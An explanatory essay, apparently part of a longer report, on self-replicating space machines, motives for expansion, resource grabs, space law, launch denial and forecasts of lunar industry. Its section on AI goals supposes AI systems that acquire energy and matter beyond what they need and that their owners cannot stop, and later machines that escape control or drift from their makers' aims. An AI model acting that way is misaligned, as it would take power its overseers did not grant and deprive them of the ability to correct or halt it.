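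We also might not see an expansion coming. If one set out towards us at 99 percent of light speed from a billion light-years away, its first light would reach us only about ten million years before the probes.

### Quiet machines

In a 2026 proposal, Ivliev expects an expansion to consist of small machines that are dormant most of the time, use little power and copy themselves only within limits. A ten-kilogram probe moving at 1 percent of light speed has 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, about as much energy as the sunlight that falls on a square kilometre of collector near the Earth in nine hours. One launch a year for 10,000 years could send a probe to each of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light-years.

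Astronomers could easily miss such machines. One survey used NASA's WISE infrared telescope to look for galaxies in which a civilisation had turned most of the starlight into waste heat, and found no obvious cases. That is good evidence against civilisations that put Dyson swarms around most of the stars in a galaxy, but it is almost no evidence about ten-kilogram machines.

Quietness alone can't explain the silence, though, because every expanding civilisation would have to stay quiet. Ivliev accepts this and thinks the most likely explanation is that no long-lived civilisation within reach ever ran automated industry in space. If so, the difficulty comes before interstellar travel, and it might still lie ahead of us.

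### Looking closer to home

Ellery argues that the Solar System is the best place to look for alien machines. A replicating probe would come here for raw materials, and the Moon would suit it better than an asteroid because gravity helps with handling and refining. Mining waste on asteroids would be hard to recognise, since an efficient replicator would leave little and the minerals could be mistaken for natural ones. Nuclear reactors on the Moon would be easier to identify, because they would change the ratios of thorium to elements such as neodymium and barium in ways that might last for billions of years. More speculatively, Ellery suggests that a probe might have buried a gift on the Moon in exchange for the materials it took.

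Systematic searches for alien probes have covered only a small part of the Solar System, according to Davenport and colleagues. Astronomers have studied three objects passing through from other stars, and all three appear to be natural. The new Rubin Observatory in Chile should find between 6 and 51 more over ten years. But telescopes can't see a suitcase-sized machine in the asteroid belt, so the absence of known probes is weak evidence that there are none.

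Finding one alien probe here would prove that machines can travel between stars. A thorough search that found nothing would make it less likely that anyone had sent probes here, but we still wouldn't know whether such probes are impossible to build or nobody ever existed to build them.

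## Would anyone have a reason to do it, and could they be stopped?

A civilisation might also know how to build such probes and choose not to. People have been able to land on the Moon since 1969, but nobody has done so since 1972. The most likely motives for colonising space with machines are profit, rivalry, a belief that expansion is good in itself, and the goals of AI systems that could use more energy and matter.

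### Profit and rivalry

Profit is a good reason to build robotic industry in space that still depends on Earth, if customers will pay for what it supplies. Any income from going to other stars would take decades to arrive, which makes profit a poor reason to go. If a probe travelled to the nearest of them at 10 percent of light speed, its first message from there would reach Earth about 46 years after launch. At 10 percent interest, $1 billion received then is worth about $12 million today.

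Rivalry can give governments a reason to go into space even without customers. The United States paid for the Apollo landings largely to beat the Soviet Union. Countries are now competing to reach the lunar south pole, where the Belfer Center expects early arrivals to gain prestige, practical advantages and influence over who comes later. NASA's acting head, Sean Duffy, said in August 2025, "We want to get there first and claim that for America." *Return to the Moon* (Nelson and Schuman, 2026) connects the remark to American plans for a 100-kilowatt nuclear reactor on the Moon by 2030.

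But rivalry can fade once somebody wins. The last Apollo crew left the Moon less than four years after the first one landed. Rivals also gain more from arriving first than from becoming self-sufficient. A government might even prefer a lunar factory that needed chips from home, because it would be easier to control.

### People who want expansion for its own sake

Someone rich enough can pay for expansion without expecting a return. Elon Musk wants to colonise Mars, and Boston Review says that he, Jeff Bezos and Richard Branson think the merits of such goals are obvious.

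In *Capturing the cosmos*, the physicist Jay Olson argues that only belief could motivate a launch to other galaxies. The backers would wait at least five million years for a picture from the nearest large galaxy. Even with very fast probes, seven in eight of the galaxies they reached could never send a message back. The backers would instead get a sense of purpose from a story about the universe that gave them a special place in it. Olson calls this a religion and expects it to turn into a cult, because nobody could change the plan after launch and the leaders would want to expel doubters before then.

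### AI systems with goals of their own

The argument that AI systems would expand for their own purposes has four premises:

- An AI system pursues a goal over many years, beyond any single task.
- More energy and matter would serve that goal, even beyond what the Earth can supply.
- The gain is worth the cost and risk of fetching them.
- The system's owners can't stop it, or don't try.

If all four are true, the AI's goal hardly matters. An AI whose goal was to prove theorems and one whose goal was to protect a government could both use more computers and power.

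The second premise fails for many goals. An AI that had to run a port until 2040 would gain little from mining Mercury. Extra resources might raise its chance of success from 99.9 to 99.99 percent, but the effort of getting them, or the risk that people would shut it down for trying, could easily outweigh that gain.

If AI systems obeyed their owners, the fourth premise would not hold. Olson argues that an instruction to stay within a small region of space is much easier to specify than one to make everyone happy. That seems right, but a clear rule helps only if the system follows it, and Forethought notes that there is no widely accepted way to align and control advanced AI. An obedient AI would also colonise space if its owner told it to, so the outcome would still depend on what people want.

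Another objection is that an AI would want its computers close together, because signals take time to travel between them. For an AI that thought a million times faster than a person, waiting 2.6 seconds for an answer from the Moon would be equivalent to a month of human thinking, and an exchange with the nearest star to more than eight million years. This is a good reason to prefer the Solar System to other stars, but a weaker reason to stay on Earth, because signals could cross a swarm of computers near the Sun in minutes and some work, such as searching for proofs, needs little communication. An AI might also want distant material just to keep it from a rival.

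### Could a modest lead win nearly everything?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson asks whether a country could come to dominate the others without fighting them. One way is for growth to speed up as an economy gets larger, so that the largest economy pulls away. If the other countries traded with one another, the leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow them. Davidson thinks AI could raise the United States' share from about a quarter to about 70 percent if its position improved as much as Britain's did during the industrial revolution. The main obstacle is that other countries can copy inventions more cheaply than the leader can develop them.

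The other route is to take unclaimed resources in space. A country that led only because of its technology would eventually run out of things to invent, and the others would catch up. If it had 90 percent of world output and, before then, took 90 percent of the Solar System's resources, its lead could become permanent. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of output could take more than 90 percent of the resources.

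The answer depends heavily on timing. Suppose two industries claim resources as they grow, until nothing is left. Except where the table shows a difference, they start at the same time and the same size, and both double every year.

| Leader's advantage | Leader's final share |
|---|---|
| 60 percent of the seed equipment | 60% |
| One-year head start | 67% |
| Five-year head start | 97% |
| 60 percent of the seed equipment, and doubling every 12 months for 30 years while the rival takes 13 | 88% |

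A modest lead in speed, unlike a modest lead in wealth, could bring the leader close to winning nearly everything. Rivals could narrow that lead by copying the leader, and they could also refuse to let it start early. Kokotajlo expects them to refuse, because no capable rival would accept the losses from a one-year delay.

Forethought compares such a grab with Russia's expansion between the mid-1500s and 1900, when the country's territory grew 50-fold. Russia still has more land than any other country but produces only about 2 percent of world output. Territory might matter more under full automation, because its owner wouldn't need people to exploit it.

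### When would the contest be decided?

Stone divides the competition into three stages, for control of the Earth, the Sun's energy and the galaxy. Stone guesses that the first stage will determine about 70 percent of humanity's long-term future, the second about 30 percent and the third almost none. A country that sent a probe to another star before anyone had a Dyson swarm would have little energy to launch it. A rival that built the first swarm could send faster probes and interfere with the lasers driving the earlier probe.

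Stone thinks a swarm would give its first builder a large advantage. In Stone's unpublished model, the area of collectors doubles every seven or eight months, growing about 80-fold in four years. If the builder had invested $500 million, a rival who noticed only after those four years would need $40 billion to catch up. If the area doubled only once a year, the rival would need $8 billion, which several companies could raise. The builder would also have to hide four years of work, perhaps by posing as an asteroid miner, and Stone is only about 20 percent sure that anyone could.

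The philosopher Will MacAskill agrees that a resource grab in the Solar System could give one country or company more power than everyone else combined. But in *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, he puts more weight on other stars than Stone does, because nearly all usable resources are there. He suggests getting governments to agree that international law forbids such grabs, or designing a fair way to divide the resources in case the present rules break down.

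The case for acting early is that countries can still enforce a rule while none has outgrown the rest, and may find it easier to agree before they know who will lead. But they could also lock in bad rules. MacAskill therefore wants new institutions to expire unless their members renew them. He cites Intelsat, the first global satellite network, whose members began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later. Expiry dates are riskier for rules about resources in space, though, because a country that had pulled far ahead by the time the rules expired would have little reason to renew them.

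### The case for restraint

Deudney (2020), in *Dark skies*, argues that expansion into space makes catastrophe more likely. Missiles already travel through space, and Deudney thinks this has raised the risk of nuclear war. An industry able to move asteroids could also aim them at the Earth. A rock 100 metres across, hitting the Earth at 20 kilometres a second, would release about 50 megatons, as much as the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. Changing its speed by two centimetres a second ten years in advance would shift it by roughly the Earth's radius. But few asteroids pass close enough for such a small push to cause a collision, and other countries would have years to push the rock away.

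Deudney also fears that distant settlements would grow apart from Earth and become its enemies. Much of his argument concerns people, but machines would raise a similar problem, because news from even the nearest star would take more than four years to reach Earth, and an order to stop would take just as long to get back.

McCluskey's *Book review* (2023) accepts most of the factual claims in Deudney's book but says it gives little support for the prediction that restraint would turn out better. The objection is strong, because restraint has dangers of its own. To keep every country and company from expanding, somebody would have to watch them all and be able to stop them. Perkovich (2022) concludes more modestly that activity in space can be safe only if governments make and enforce rules.

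### What the law forbids

More than 110 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, have joined the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 (*Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*). It bars countries from claiming the Moon or any other celestial body "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". It also bans nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on celestial bodies, but not weapons that only pass through space, according to the Indian think tank IDSA (2025).

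Countries are still allowed to build on the Moon. They keep control of their equipment, and others must consult them before doing anything that might interfere with it. Nelson and Schuman conclude that occupying ground can't alone count as claiming it, although nobody knows how long an occupation can last before it does. A country could therefore put a power plant on the best polar ridge and, in practice, keep others away.

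The Outer Space Treaty has no rule about who owns extracted material. Supporters of mining compare it to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the ocean. The comparison works well for a few tonnes of regolith but badly for a company that turns a whole asteroid into solar collectors, since nothing would be left for anyone else to use.

Some countries have adopted the fishing view in law. A 2015 American law lets citizens own and sell what they extract in space, as the lawyer Peter Beshar explains on a Kratos podcast, and Luxembourg and Japan have similar laws. The Artemis Accords, a non-binding agreement that the United States launched in 2020, state that extracting resources isn't necessarily a territorial claim. They also provide for temporary "safety zones" around equipment, where others should coordinate before they act. Vietnam became the 78th country to sign in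 October 2026, according to NASA (2026). China has not signed, so the accords don't settle the question between it and the United States, the two most likely rivals. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would have treated lunar resources as a common heritage, but none of the three countries that have launched people into orbit joined it.

Self-replicating machines would expose another gap in the Outer Space Treaty. A country keeps jurisdiction over objects it launches, but machines built from regolith by other machines would not have been launched. The treaty also relies on governments to authorise and supervise their companies. If an AI system escaped its owners' control, the launching country might have to pay for any damage, but it couldn't make the machines obey. Any country can also leave the treaty on a year's notice.

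### Could anyone block the launches?

Governments have more control over rockets than over anything already in space. The FAA licenses American launches, and landing a 100-tonne seed on the Moon would take about ten Starship flights from a few well-known sites. Cutting off supplies would work only until the industry became self-sustaining. After that, if the number of machines doubled every year, governments that waited ten years to act would face about a thousand times as many.

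A country that got out first might try to trap everyone else by filling low orbits with debris. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) estimates the danger to a rocket passing through:

expected hits = debris per cubic metre × rocket's area × relative speed × time

chance of getting through = e^(−expected hits)

At present the formula gives about one fatal hit per two million launches, because a rocket spends only minutes in the crowded region. With 500,000 times as much dangerous debris, a rocket would suffer 0.25 fatal hits on average, and 78 percent of launches would still get through. But if the average rose to seven, it would take about 1,000 launches for a better than even chance that one got through, and at 15 it would take more than two million.

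Forethought's paper *Could space debris block access to outer space* estimates that about a million tons of debris, in the most harmful sizes and orbits, would make ordinary launches unworkable. Better shielding would raise the amount needed, and nobody could put that much mass in orbit secretly. In a discussion of the paper, its author says deliberate debris matters much less than it first seemed and suspects that other ways of blocking launches would work better.

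### Is one expander enough?

Even if almost everyone chose restraint, one exception could undo it. Olson imagines that humanity rejects expansion for 1,000 years and then briefly relents, long enough for somebody to launch a single self-replicating probe. Over billions of years, the result would be much the same as if nobody had ever objected. A simple formula shows why time favours the exception:

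chance that nobody launches = (1 − yearly chance for each actor)^(actors × years)

If ten actors each had a 0.1 percent chance of launching in any year, the chance that none had launched would be 37 percent after a century and about one in 22,000 after 1,000 years. If only one launch in ten led to lasting expansion, the chance that no lasting expansion had begun would be 90 percent after a century and 37 percent after 1,000 years. Obstacles that make success less likely therefore delay expansion. To prevent it permanently, something would have to make success impossible or keep lowering its yearly chance towards zero.

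An expander first needs the means to launch. Olson expects small, secretive groups to launch the probes, because any particular moral aim would have more opponents than supporters. But accelerating 500 tonnes to 10 percent of light speed would take as much energy as humanity uses in four months, which a small group could hardly hide. Its best hope would be a replicator weighing grams, the least proven part of the scheme. Large states and companies are more likely to have the means, and they are easier to watch than small groups.

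Any attempt to expand must also avoid being stopped. The formula treats the actors as independent, but a single power that controlled every launch could reduce all their chances at once. Olson argues that opponents of expansion would have to send out their own probes to guard other worlds. If the only threat comes from the Solar System, guarding it seems to be enough. But they would have to guard it without a lapse, and any power able to do that could also decide to expand.

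Finally, the machines must keep their aims for long enough. Forethought suggests that people could store and copy an AI's values much as religions and states have preserved their founding texts. Exact copies wouldn't guarantee the same behaviour, since machines that learn could come to interpret an old instruction differently. But expansion could continue if only some lines of machines kept building and launching. Those lines would reach the next stars even if their makers' original aims had been lost.

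## Why do estimates of the timescale differ so much?

Olson expects the first self-replicating probe to launch "late this century". Other forecasts about machines in space range from about five years to never. Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because the forecasters are predicting different events. Decades or centuries could separate the first AI that can design a factory, the first factory on the Moon and the first Dyson swarm.

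### What the forecasts are about

The earliest dates concern AI alone. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outdo top human experts at virtually all white-collar tasks before 2028. Full automation would come later, once robots could do the physical work too. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, although the group urges companies to do so.

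In February 2026 Musk wrote that SpaceX was now working towards a "self-growing city" on the Moon, which might take less than ten years, whereas Mars would take more than 20 (Bloomberg Government, *Musk Shifts Focus to Moon as Mars Mission Remains Years Away*, 2026). In July he talked of taking tens of thousands of people to a lunar base within ten years, but admitted that this was a rather outrageous number, since only a dozen or so people have ever been to the Moon (Folk, *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna*, 2026).

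In August Musk described the lunar factories to investors. Starships would land "a lot of tonnage", and robots would help build factories to make solar panels and radiators for AI satellites, and a mass driver to launch the satellites. Musk thought this could reach 1,000 times the Earth's economy "in terms of intelligence launched to space", and maybe a million times. According to Wall (2026), in *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon*, he gave no details of the robot workforce. In September he predicted that industry on the Moon and Mars would grow until it reached natural limits. Rochefort (2026), in *Jusqu'à ce que l'on atteigne les limites naturelles*, presents the predicted growth as faster than a doubling every year.

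These lunar factories would still depend on Earth, because SpaceX plans to ship their chips from there. Musk expects a self-sufficient city, one that makes everything from food to microchips, to take much longer. Teslarati reports that he thinks Mars could have one in 30 years at best, if the amount of cargo sent there grows exponentially with each launch window.

Musk's most precise forecast is about computing. He told an interviewer in February that in five years SpaceX would probably be launching more AI into space every year than the total running on Earth, according to Fortune (2026). A fuller quotation in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* puts the amount at a few hundred gigawatts a year or more. At SpaceX's figure of 14 kilograms per kilowatt, 300 gigawatts of equipment would weigh 4.2 million tonnes. Launching it would take 42,000 Starship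 flights a year carrying 100 tonnes each, about four times Musk's target for 2030.

In the essay *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, Jordan Stone estimates that building a Dyson swarm would take 20 to 60 years. Stone later described this range as just the subjective opinion of someone who had spent a decent amount of time on the subject. A 100-tonne seed would have to double about 61 times to become a full swarm, so the range implies one doubling every four to twelve months. Doubling every twelve months matches Binder's estimate for automated industry on Earth, and doubling every four months is three times as fast.

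| Forecast | Subject | Date | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues: AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 | No large deliberate slowdown |
| Binder: automated industry doubles in size | Industry on Earth | About once a year after full automation | Owners who reinvest everything |
| Musk: each year's launches carry more AI than runs on Earth | Space | 2031 | Tens of thousands of Starship flights a year |
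| Musk: a "self-growing city" on the Moon | Space | Before 2036 | Cheap, frequent lunar landings |
| Musk: industry on the Moon and Mars more than doubles every year | Space industry | Until it reaches natural limits | Factories that make most of their own equipment |
| Musk: a self-sufficient city on Mars | Space | 30 years at best | Cargo that grows with every launch window |
| Stone: a Dyson swarm | Space industry | 20 to 60 years of construction | A doubling every 4 to 12 months |
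| Olson: the first self-replicating probe leaves for the stars | Space | Late this century | Replicators small enough to send very fast |

Olson's date depends almost entirely on how soon somebody can build a tiny replicator. It doesn't depend on a Dyson swarm, because launching a small probe takes little energy by the standards of a whole civilisation. Mind Matters' *Will the Driving Force for Space Exploration Be a Religious Cult?* (2024) objects that people have to think in decades, and quotes the astronomer Seth Shostak as saying that today's fastest rockets would need 100,000 years to reach the next star. That is a good objection to plans that use today's rockets, but Olson's probes travel at a good fraction of the speed of light. Part of his schedule is still impossible. He expects every star visible at night to host intelligent life within 1,000 years of the launch, but Deneb, one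 of the brightest, is well over 1,000 light-years away.

### How hard is the engineering?

The most dramatic forecasts combine a claim about AI with a claim about engineering. Epoch AI finds the claim about AI quite plausible, since AI might improve very quickly once it had automated AI research. But it objects that almost nobody has worked out how hard it would be to build a Dyson swarm or a replicating probe.

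A forecaster using Epoch AI's method might assume that each AI can replace a remote worker and needs one H100 chip to run, and then ask what changes if it works 100 times faster. For a lunar seed, the answer depends on how much of the work is thinking:

development time = thinking time ÷ speed-up + time spent waiting for tests

Suppose human engineers would need 20 years.

| Share of the 20 years spent waiting | AI thinks 10 times faster | AI thinks 100 times faster |
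|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8 years | 2.2 years |
| 50% | 11 years | 10.1 years |
| 80% | 16.4 years | 16 years |

Two people could therefore agree completely about AI, yet one could expect the seed in two years and the other in 16 because they disagree about furnaces, bearings and how long a chip line takes to debug. AI could also shorten the waiting, but nobody has published an estimate of how much it would help with a lunar factory.

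One of the three objections Epoch AI answers is that people have already done the work it proposes. Economists have estimated how AI might affect growth, but an economy a hundred times larger might or might not have sent anything to the stars. Armstrong and Sandberg worked through the engineering of replicating probes but didn't specify what AI would contribute. Epoch AI knows of only one public example that combines the economics with the engineering, Binder's design for lightweight solar power in an economy with abundant robot labour.

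Another objection is that the future is too uncertain for such exercises. Epoch AI replies that they need only show a plausible route to a technology, which is easier than predicting when it will arrive. The writer Arthur C. Clarke, for example, described about 19 years in advance how three satellites above the equator could relay radio and telephone signals around the world. He was right about the orbits but expected the stations to be crewed rather than automated.

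The last objection is that nobody can model a mind much cleverer than their own. Epoch AI suggests first considering a billion AIs that only match the best human experts. If they could build a technology within a few years, a billion cleverer ones surely could too. If they couldn't, cleverer ones still might, but both sides would at least know which extra ability they were arguing about.

### What the sceptics claim

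Some sceptics doubt that the machines will work any time soon. Robin Wordsworth, a planetary scientist at Harvard, points out that even the simplest bacterium can grow, which no machine in space has done. Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025), which discusses Wordsworth's essay, calls a von Neumann probe "far beyond our capabilities". That describes current technology and doesn't predict when such a probe could be built. Wordsworth expects machines to become more lifelike, with better self-assembly and parts that regenerate. A reader commented on the post that machines needn't copy biology, since they could make most of their own parts and receive the high-tech ones from elsewhere. That is a fair answer for industry near the Earth, but a probe at another star would have nobody to supply those parts.

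Others accept that AI will be powerful but doubt that the world will change at the same speed. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the pace will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's abilities. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They don't regard such delays as fixed, and want people to ask how to speed up testing. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

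Designing a seed factory is open-ended work, though tests can check much of it, such as whether a furnace melts the rock. Organisations would also slow the project on Earth, because they have to fund it, license the launches and approve the tests. But a robot factory on the Moon would have no existing staff to retrain and no neighbours to persuade. Kapoor and colleagues' argument is therefore a good reason to expect a late start, but a much weaker reason to expect slow growth afterwards.

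Most of the economists in the survey described earlier were sceptical about rapid growth. Their median forecast implies a doubling time of 20 years, so 20 doublings would take four centuries. The survey asked about the American economy, not industry in space, so this calculation only illustrates how much slower growth would lengthen the timescale.

### Four inputs

Most of these disagreements are about four numbers: when full automation arrives; how long it takes to develop, test and land a seed; how fast the industry doubles; and how large it has to become.

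finish date = date of full automation + development time + doubling time × number of doublings

The three cases below all start with a 100-tonne seed. Their values are illustrative, chosen to cover most of the views above.

| | Optimistic | Middling | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 2030 | 2040 | 2070 |
| Developing, testing and landing the seed | 3 years | 10 years | 30 years |
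| Doubling time | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
| Final size | 100 million tonnes of machinery | Collectors for a millionth of the Sun's light | A full Dyson swarm |
| Number of doublings | 20 | 41 | 61 |
| Finish date | 2053 | 2173 | 2710 |

The optimistic case has an early date partly because its goal is easier. The next table starts with the middling case and changes one input at a time to show the effect of each.

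| Input changed | Finish with the optimistic value | Finish with the sceptical value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of full automation | 2163 | 2203 | 40 years |
| Development of the seed | 2166 | 2193 | 27 years |
| Doubling time | 2091 | 2460 | 369 years |
| Final size | 2110 | 2233 | 123 years |

The doubling time of industry affects the estimates by far the most. People argue much more about when AI will surpass human experts, although that shifts the estimates here by only a few decades. Their focus makes more sense for somebody who already expects industry to double every year. In the optimistic case, delaying full automation from 2030 to 2070 adds 40 years, almost exactly as much as raising the goal to a full Dyson swarm.

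The inputs also affect one another. Better AI would probably design a better seed and find ways to make it grow faster, so people who expect AI early tend to be optimistic about the other inputs too. This pushes the forecasts further apart than any single input would.

A constant doubling time is the formula's weakest assumption. Lunar industry might take five years to double at first, while its machines were crude and parts were scarce, and then speed up. If the first ten doublings took five years each and the other 31 took one year each, the middling goal would need 81 years of growth, compared with 205 if every doubling took five years.

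Spending more at the start can replace some of the early doublings. Landing 10,000 tonnes of equipment instead of 100 tonnes removes the need for between six and seven doublings, which saves about 20 years at the middle pace. At the Starship prices estimated earlier, landing that much would cost roughly $15 billion to $105 billion, not counting the equipment. This is the best argument for Musk's plan to start by landing a lot of tonnage. But SpaceX's space division lost $542 million in the quarter he was discussing, according to Kovac, so SpaceX might need someone else to fund the plan.

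The formula doesn't cover the possibility that the industry is never finished. That would happen if its machines wore out faster than they could replace themselves, if it couldn't make some essential part and Earth stopped supplying it, or if nobody wanted to build it.

### How past forecasts turned out

People have been predicting industry in space for half a century, and most of the dates have passed. O'Neill's 1974 timetable put 10,000 people in an orbiting colony as early as 1988. The International Space Station usually holds seven people and has cost around $150 billion.

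| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| O'Neill, 1974: an orbiting colony of 10,000 people as early as 1988 | Nobody has started one |
| NASA, early 1970s: about 50 Space Shuttle flights a year | Nine in the busiest year, 1985 |
| Musk, 2011: a Falcon 9 rocket whose two stages both fly again | The booster first flew again in 2017, and SpaceX gave up on reusing the upper stage |
| Deep Space Industries, 2013: asteroid prospectors from 2015 | The company never reached an asteroid |
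| Musk, 2017: cargo ships on Mars in 2022 and people in 2024 | No Starship had left for Mars by December 2026 |
| Forecasters, 2021: AI scores about 13 percent on a test of hard maths problems by mid-2022 | It scored 50 percent |

O'Neill's colony forecast assumed cheap, frequent Shuttle flights, so it failed when the Shuttle forecast did. Lunar factories have even more prerequisites, including refuelling in orbit, reliable landings, power, smelting and robots that can do repairs. If five such prerequisites each had an independent 70 percent chance of being ready on time, the chance of all five being ready would be 17 percent.

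Musk has moved his target date for Mars several times since 2017. In 2025 he was aiming to send five uncrewed Starships carrying Tesla's robots there in 2026, according to Scientific American's *Elon Musk says SpaceX will prioritize a city on the moon*. SpaceX then put the Moon first and told investors it was targeting an uncrewed lunar landing in March 2027, according to Slashdot's *SpaceX Prioritizes Lunar 'Self-Growing City' Over Mars Project, Musk Says*. A fully loaded lander would need about nine tanker flights, which would take a year and a half at Starship's launch rate in late 2026.

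The Chinese blogger NASA爱好者 (2026) argues in *SpaceX的终极赌注* that Musk's forecasts are often too early but almost never wrong in direction. The examples are impressive. SpaceX has flown astronauts, reused boosters hundreds of times and made a large business of satellite internet, a field in which many earlier companies went bankrupt. However, a forecast with no deadline can hardly fail, so being right about direction doesn't help much in judging whether lunar factories will take ten years or a hundred.

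Reusable rockets also show that a failed forecast can come true later with a different vehicle. Falcon 9 launched more than 50 times in 2022, about four decades after NASA had expected the Shuttle to reach that rate.

AI progress has been both slower and faster than forecast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the figure to about 75 percent. In August 2026, under even the group's most aggressive model, there was less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be making AI progress at least 1.7 times as fast in November. That November, the group concluded from estimates by METR, which tests AI systems, that AI was already making progress at the AI company Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast, five months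 earlier than in the scenario.

Software developers can try a new version within hours, while rocket engineers may wait months for the next flight, which probably explains part of the difference between the two records. A lunar factory needs both kinds of progress. The AI record is a reason to take early dates for full automation seriously, but the seed's schedule would probably be more like a rocket's. SpaceX announced its Falcon Heavy rocket in 2011 and planned to launch it about two years later, but the first launch took roughly three times as long as planned and came in 2018. If the "self-growing city" were delayed by the same factor, Musk's ten years would become about 30, and the city would be built in the mid-2050s.
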